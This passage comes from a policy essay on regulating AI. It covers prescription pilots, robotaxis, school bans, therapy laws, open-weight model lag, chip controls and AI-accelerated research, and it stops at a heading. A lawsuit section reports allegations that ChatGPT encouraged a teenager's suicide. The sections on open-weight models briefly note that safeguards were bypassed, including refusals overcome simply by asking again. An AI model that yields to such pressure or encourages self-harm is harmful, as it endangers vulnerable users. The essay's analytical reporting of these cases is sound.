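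In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every hundred requests, the software recommended a renewal that the reviewing doctor disagreed with. Some of these disagreements were probably harmless, and the sample was small. But Utah's medical licensing board had already recommended suspending the programme in April, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment.

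In October, Utah added three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors must still review every acne case (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). In November, ten months after Utah announced autonomous renewals, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal in the original pilot (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026).

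Other states are writing their own rules. By the end of July, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care this year, Tanner reports. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, warned that companies may decide smaller states are not worth the trouble. If approval cost $2 million in each state, it would come to about 5 cents per resident in California and more than $3 in Wyoming.

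A 2016 law exempts software that only advises a doctor from the approval rule if the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice. Some 170 hospitals and other providers adopted a tool from Epic, a medical records company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did not have to undergo FDA review, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. In 2022 the FDA indicated that many such predictors were medical devices. Hospitals kept using uncleared ones, and the agency is not known to have acted against any hospital for doing so. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026.

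### Driving

California lets driverless cars onto its roads in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human at the wheel, testing without one, and commercial use. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

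That October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her and dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

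California left Waymo's permits in place. In August 2024, Waymo was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week across all its cities. In September 2026, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it was operating in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a ride (Waymo 2026, *From the road*).

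Companies can hardly evade these permits, because a fleet of driverless taxis is easy to spot and operators must report their rides. The permits have kept out an operator that lost the regulator's trust, but they have not stopped the technology from spreading. Cost may now be a more pressing problem for Waymo in California, because its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

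### Schools

On 2 September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for public school students through eighth grade (about age 14). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students and applies to AI tutors as well as chatbots, according to Taitt's *NYC schools ban AI for students through 8th grade*. High school students may use a limited set of approved tools. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans.

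Los Angeles announced a one-year AI moratorium the same week for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that it applies to generative AI on the district's devices. Software blocks the tools on school laptops and tablets, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

Both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after it appeared and then changed their minds. New York imposed its block in January 2023, and by May its chancellor wanted to embrace the technology. The new bans have more support. In New York, parents forced the district to shelve a looser draft policy from March. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) describes parents who accuse schools of experimenting on children with unproven technology.

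There is little evidence on compliance after three months. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that switching off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Even a perfect block would cover only the school's own equipment. Students can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on personal devices and accounts, as *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026) points out.

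### Therapy

Illinois has forbidden AI therapy since August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some support tasks, but the AI may not make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law that took effect a month earlier bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah's milder law permits mental health chatbots but requires companies to tell users that the chatbots are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data.

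The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that companies had responded to these laws in different ways. The maker of Ash, a therapy app, blocked new users in Illinois. Another company stopped using therapeutic terms for its chatbot, and others made no changes while they waited for the law to become clearer.

The laws mostly do not cover general chatbots, because companies do not market them as therapy. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week, more users than most specialised apps have in total.

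### Liability and insurance

Where no rule forbids such conversations, a company may still be liable for the harm they cause. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods. The company now faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users.

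Lawsuits have so far done more to change who can use chatbots, and how, than to take them off the market. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine suit. Character.AI, which faced similar claims, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

The effect of a lawsuit depends on the size of the company. If a company with a billion users lost twelve cases at $50 million each, it would owe 60 cents a user. A therapy app with 100,000 users that lost one such case would owe $500 a user and probably close. Liability is therefore most dangerous for small companies that build specialised products, even if those products are safer than a general chatbot.

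Insurance normally lets small companies survive such risks, but insurers are wary of AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Insurers worry about many customers suffering a loss at once. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the clinics rely on one model that has a 1 percent chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. Nuclear operators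 faced a similar problem until Congress capped their liability in 1957, and AI companies have no such cap.

A clinic whose insurance excludes AI can still use it but has to pay any AI-related claims itself. Because the exclusions are optional and some insurers sell special AI cover, the exclusions will probably slow adoption unevenly.

### Why high-stakes work adopts AI slowly

Most of these rules are recent, but AI has long been slow to spread in high-stakes work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that this will continue. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not change the economy suddenly. Factories, for example, took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had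 to redesign them around it.

Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. Epic's sepsis tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

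They also describe a feedback loop in which a better self-driving system can drive in more varied conditions, which provides data to improve it further. A program that learns chess by playing itself can go through such a loop in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe.

The evidence from 2026 fits much of this. No language model is on the FDA's list, and doctors still approve Utah's prescriptions. Hospitals that adopt AI often use it alongside staff. The British magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, yet by 2025 it employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

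Waymo's record supports the account of the past better than it supports the forecast. The feedback loop was slow for many years, but once the cars were reliable enough for regulators, rides multiplied within two years. A long delay in a high-stakes field can therefore end abruptly. If doctors come to agree with 99 percent of Doctronic's recommendations, its prescribing could expand just as suddenly.

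Their argument also covers institutions better than individuals. A hospital has to test a model, train staff and satisfy its lawyers before using it, while a patient only has to open an app. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related exception, which is that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational change. Even within institutions, the delay is shorter where no licence is required. Programmers don't need one, and although Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest in 2025, programmers have since handed over much of their work.

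### What closed jobs do to economic growth

A rule that closes one kind of work to AI can limit how much the rest of the economy gains from it. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 20 do tasks that the law reserves for humans, and every product needs reserved and open tasks in fixed proportions. AI takes over all the open tasks at almost no cost, and the 80 displaced workers retrain for the reserved ones. With all 100 workers doing reserved tasks, output is five times what it was and cannot rise further, however capable the AI becomes.

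If a share s of work, measured by cost, stays closed to AI, output can rise to at most 1/s times its original level. The limit is fivefold for s = 0.2 and twofold for s = 0.5. Reaching it requires displaced workers to move into the closed jobs. If the state issued no new licences, the same people would do the closed work and output would not rise at all.

Substitution weakens the bound. If consultations with doctors stay expensive while everything else becomes cheap, people may find ways to manage with fewer of them. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as people can swap one input for another more easily. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the gain for an economy in which AI supplies unlimited work on every open task. For σ between 0 and 1, their result is equivalent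 to

maximum rise in output = (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of work closed to AI | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 8.5 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which would make the bound very loose. But those estimates describe substitution between capital and labour across the American economy. Replacing a legally required signature may be much harder, which would put σ nearer to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu also caution that unlimited AI work is a strong assumption. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if no tasks are closed to AI.

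The share s measures only the work that humans must do, which may be much less than the size of the protected industry. Health care accounts for about 18 percent of American spending. If the law reserved all health care work for people, s would be 0.18 and the bound with fixed proportions would be about 5.6 times. If people had to do only a tenth of that work, such as checking and signing, s would fall to 0.018 and the bound would rise to about 56 times. A rule that requires a doctor's approval therefore restrains growth less as AI prepares more of each case and the approval takes less time.

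Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They mention laws that keep AI out of courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision as one way to create a bottleneck. But the rules would have to last for decades across much of the world, while the possible gains would give governments strong reasons to abandon them and cheaper training would make them harder to enforce. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power.

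Their main historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. It banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. This is better evidence about stopping a technology from spreading abroad than about limiting its use at home. States have kept unlicensed people from practising medicine for more than a century, although many of them would have liked to practise. But medical licensing never stood in the way of a tenfold rise in output. If production needs different kinds of work in fixed proportions, a country that closed half its work to AI could at most double its output. Its voters would find it hard to ignore a neighbour that closed only a tenth and could increase its output tenfold.

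### Where the limits leak

As AI succeeds in the sectors open to it, pressure grows to allow it in the closed ones. In the economy of 100 workers, the tasks reserved for humans rise from 20 percent of costs to nearly all of them. The more people pay for human work that AI could do, the more they gain by evading or repealing the rule.

Private use is the easiest way around these limits. A student barred from using a chatbot in class can ask the same question at home, and a patient can describe symptoms to a model that no regulator has approved for diagnosis. A New York teacher told Mills Rodrigo that some adults already use chatbots as free therapy. The law can still withhold whatever needs an institution's cooperation, such as a prescription drug, an insurance payment or a mark on an exam. But it can do little to restrict advice, which is most of what a therapist or tutor provides.

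Companies can also relabel the product. They can market a sepsis predictor as support for a doctor's decision, or an AI counsellor as a tool for self-care. The software may be identical, but the company no longer claims that it does the reserved job. Regulators can look past the label to how people use the product, though this takes more staff and leads to more lawsuits than checking an advertisement.

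Lobbying grows once people can see the benefits. Ash's maker turned away users in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators. In Congress, a bill introduced in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Robotaxi passengers could become a more powerful lobby, because a state that withdrew Waymo's permits would now be taking away a service people use every day.

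Visible harms also lead people to lobby for restrictions. Parents in New York and Los Angeles campaigned for tighter limits, citing the technology's record in schools. Both districts have a year to write longer-term policies, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if they try to lift the bans as quietly as they did in 2023.

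## How rival suppliers and open-weight models shorten a cap

Buyers who cannot get a model from one company can turn to another that offers something as good. Most limits on AI bind only some suppliers. An American order binds American companies, and a developer's promise binds only that developer. Such a cap lasts only as long as it takes a supplier outside it to match the withheld capability and offer it to buyers.

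Anthropic's cap on hacking ability began on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model only to approved organisations. In May, Dario Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By 17 September, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 too could build complete exploits unaided, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. On that account, the cap had lasted little more than five months.

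Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when a rival looks careless, but outside evidence partly supports its finding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That level is around or slightly below Mythos Preview's, so the cap may have held a little longer than Anthropic's account implies.

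### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to count the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached a score to when a company published the weights (trained parameters) of a model with an equal score. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind on release.

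The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December, when Fable 5.2 led with 368. Some capabilities therefore stay exclusive for longer than the lag at release suggests. If a new open model arrives every three months and matches the frontier of two months earlier, a capability takes two to five months to reach an open model, depending on whether it just makes or just misses a release.

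Researchers also measure the gap in index points and convert it into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models from January to May 2026 equals nearly seven months. Epoch AI reports an average lag of only four months, mainly because it defines catching up generously. It resamples its benchmark results many times and counts an open model as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's central score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

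Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare open and closed models by the length of tasks they can complete. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so open models lag by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. Mozilla estimates that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but their progress may slow as their developers run out of finished work to imitate.

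### How far behind rivals are

Estimates differ considerably even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared its score on another Artificial Analysis index with those of closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into, as it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

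| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

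Public benchmarks may understate how far follower models trail the leaders. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or the answers may end up in its training data. On the public SWE-bench Verified test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42 and 78. The private test may be harder, but Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2, its own model, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

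Kimi K3.1 Pro is also uneven across tasks. It nearly equals Claude Opus 5.5 as a programming agent, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scores 38 percent on a scientific computing test, where Opus scores 63 and GPT-6 Astra 68. The cap may already have ended for a buyer who needs only programming, while a laboratory that needs scientific computing may have to wait much longer.

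It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that the lag for hacking fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and says it has broadly held since. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag in general capability rose from three months to four. Three to seven months seems a reasonable estimate for well-tested skills, and up to ten months for abilities that public benchmarks measure badly.

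These figures suggest how long a government could delay its own companies' releases before foreign rivals overtake them. If those rivals are five months behind and every American model goes on sale two months late, American companies still sell the best models. If the delay grows to eight months, a foreign company has the better product for the last three. The restrictions of June 2026 and the 30-day reviews that followed were short enough to avoid this. A ceiling on capability would eventually delay American models by more than any lag.

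Rival suppliers can undercut a cap without publishing their models' weights. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, it kept the weights private and claimed performance comparable to that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Foreign customers can use such a model over the internet, but Alibaba can still withdraw it, and a government can try to block access.

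### What closes the gap

Followers know that a result is possible and often know how to achieve it. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek took 130 days to match that month's frontier with its R1 model. DeepSeek then published its method for anyone to use.

Training a model to a given capability also takes less computation each year. If the requirement falls k-fold a year, a rival with 1/r of the leader's computation can reach the same capability after ln(r) ÷ ln(k) years, even if its own computation never grows. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly decline. At that rate, a rival with a third of the leader's computation needs about seven months, and one with a tenth needs about 15.

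Some followers have been much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations and training GPT-5 took roughly 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. The formula predicts a lag of 16 months, but Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 in less than six months. The GPT-5 figure is speculative and the sixfold rate is uncertain, but more efficient training alone probably does not explain so short a lag.

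Distillation may explain some of the difference, since training on a leading model's replies costs far less than discovering how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Kimi K3, released in July, fits this explanation. It came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but did much worse in mathematics and hacking, which The Decoder describes as a possible sign of distillation. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test of writing exploits, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Safeguards could have caused such a weakness, since a rival cannot copy answers that a model refuses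 to give, but heavy tuning to the popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

Either way, the weakness did not last. Moonshot trained the same base model much further, and by autumn K3.1 Pro had raised the score on one hacking test from 58 to 95 percent, although the company had removed material about cyberattacks. Developers evidently do not need a leader's answers to build this ability. Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, so rivals could hardly have trained on its output, yet its lead lasted only about five months.

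Theft would shorten the lag most, and it would also expose models that a developer had never released. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3.1 Pro, with three trillion parameters, takes up three terabytes. Copying it over a gigabit connection takes about seven hours, so a developer can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its servers.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

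Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours in June because every request went through computers under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible because people can pass copies on.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people who had already downloaded them kept their copies.

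Safeguards trained into an open-weight model offer little protection, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining by asking again a few times.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Holding K3.1 Pro in memory at one byte per parameter would take at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips, so most people would have to rent computers from a cloud company. A government could require these companies to refuse certain models, at least within its own territory. This might delay misuse by individuals, but probably not for long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year.

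### What keeps rivals behind

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has repeatedly changed the limit on chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions to comply with the first rules, but officials banned most of those a year later. In April 2025 they restricted the H20, another chip made for China, then allowed its sale again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and the following month the Commerce Department began considering licence applications case by case.

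Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips if each sold for $30,000. The controls have still made computing power scarcer in China, and a company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

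Leaders can also keep their methods secret, and they have information that followers lack. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. A company that releases its weights sees much less of how people use them. It also earns less from each user, so it has less to spend on the next model.

The lag also depends on government policy. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, the leading open-weight model would be Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi, and the lag behind the frontier would grow from about three months to about six. The Chinese companies could still sell access to their models unless Beijing restricted that too.

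### Koonin's case against controlling the frontier

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but cannot control its development worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) accepts that rules for AI in hiring, lending, diagnosis and driverless cars are workable, since the users are within a government's jurisdiction. But he says dozens of countries are developing AI, using published knowledge and chips that anyone can buy.

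Koonin gives three reasons why an international limit would fail. Inspectors could not verify it, because from outside, a computer training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, needs large plants that satellites can see, and even a biological weapons programme may have to order DNA from companies that screen their customers. Governments would also have strong reasons to cheat, because AI brings military as well as economic power. And voters would not support restraint for long, since it would deprive them of better medicine, farming and software. Koonin contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which most countries could give up without making their citizens poorer.

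A cap on deployed AI falls between Koonin's two categories. A government can stop its companies from selling a model at home, but the rule loses much of its effect once a foreign model matches the one it restricts. The government could then ban the foreign model. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies would probably obey, but someone who had already downloaded the weights could ignore the ban. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

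The best reply to Koonin's point about verification is that governments could track chips instead of trying to detect models from space. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", which is true for a modest model but not for a frontier one. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory used with them. Governments could require these suppliers to record who buys AI chips, and could inspect the largest data centres.

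Controlling chips becomes less effective over time because training a model to a given capability takes less and less computation. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, if each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, the same capability would take about 5,400 chips a year later and 900 the year after that. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of a building with 32,000 chips, but 900 would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre. Chip controls could therefore lengthen the lag at the frontier by months or a few years, but could not keep a fixed level of capability out of reach permanently.

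### What an agreement with China could cover

Koonin's objection about self-interest is harder to answer. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose Hoover paper Koonin summarises, thinks the race between the two superpowers is dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente built on AI arms control. Such an agreement would need few members. Every model that Raschka discusses comes from the United States or China, so if both governments restrained their companies, how long a cap lasted would depend on suppliers in other countries, which are probably further behind.

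An agreement about releases would also be much easier to verify than one about development. Suppose both governments promised to stop companies from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability. Foreign testers could download any published model and measure it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Secret military and internal use would remain hard to detect, but a cap on deployed AI does not cover them. More seriously, testers would discover a violation only after people had begun downloading the model, when the release could not be reversed.

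China has some reason to want such a limit, because criminals can use a downloadable hacking model against Chinese companies too. But it also has reasons to refuse, because open models win foreign users for Chinese firms and are part of the government's diplomacy. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

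In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on a narrower limit, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Koonin thinks similar agreements are possible on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, because such uses do great harm and have few benefits. Hacking ability is harder to limit by treaty, because attackers and the programmers who repair software use the same skill to find flaws.

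## Stronger models inside the laboratories, and proposals to slow the frontier

A limit on release leaves the developer free to use its best model internally. The model can write software, run experiments and help design its successor while the products on sale stay the same. In August 2026 Anthropic's best internal model was about a month ahead of Mythos 5. By early December the company's best internal model led Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points on its capabilities index, or between four and five months of progress at 1.5 points a month. Timing may explain part of the increase, since the gap between a company's internal and released models is largest just before a release and smallest just after one.

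The gap can widen without any change in the rules if internal models also speed up research. If the frontier gains 14 points a year and every model reaches customers six months late, deployed AI trails by 7 points. If developers then use their unreleased models to double the pace of research, the same delay leaves deployed AI 14 points behind.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment,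 though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's capabilities index and varies with the method used.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
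| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

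Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

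### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, while other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

Anthropic's own figures on programming support the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. The result depends on how much research relies on code. In a standard economic model that gives code and all other inputs equal weight, eight times the code with no increase in other inputs produces √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If code has a weight of one third, research exactly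 doubles. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may be generous if AI writes more lines than a person would.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still weak, so Anthropic's may only reflect its adoption of the same training method a year later. On this account, each company moved once to a faster but steady pace, and the speedup is not compounding.

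OpenAI's data on pretraining fit that account less well, because reasoning training comes after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the error of 13 OpenAI models in predicting a fixed set of text, measured before any further training. Until early 2026 the error fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The data cannot show whether AI caused the change, but they suggest that something beyond reasoning training sped up in 2026.

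The cause matters because Anthropic has promised to treat AI-driven acceleration as a warning sign. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

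The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside an uncertainty that runs from 1.3 to 3, so the public statement implied a precision that nobody had. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

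METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away. Reaching it that soon would require the speed-up to keep compounding, and nostalgebraist disputes that it will.

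### Overhang

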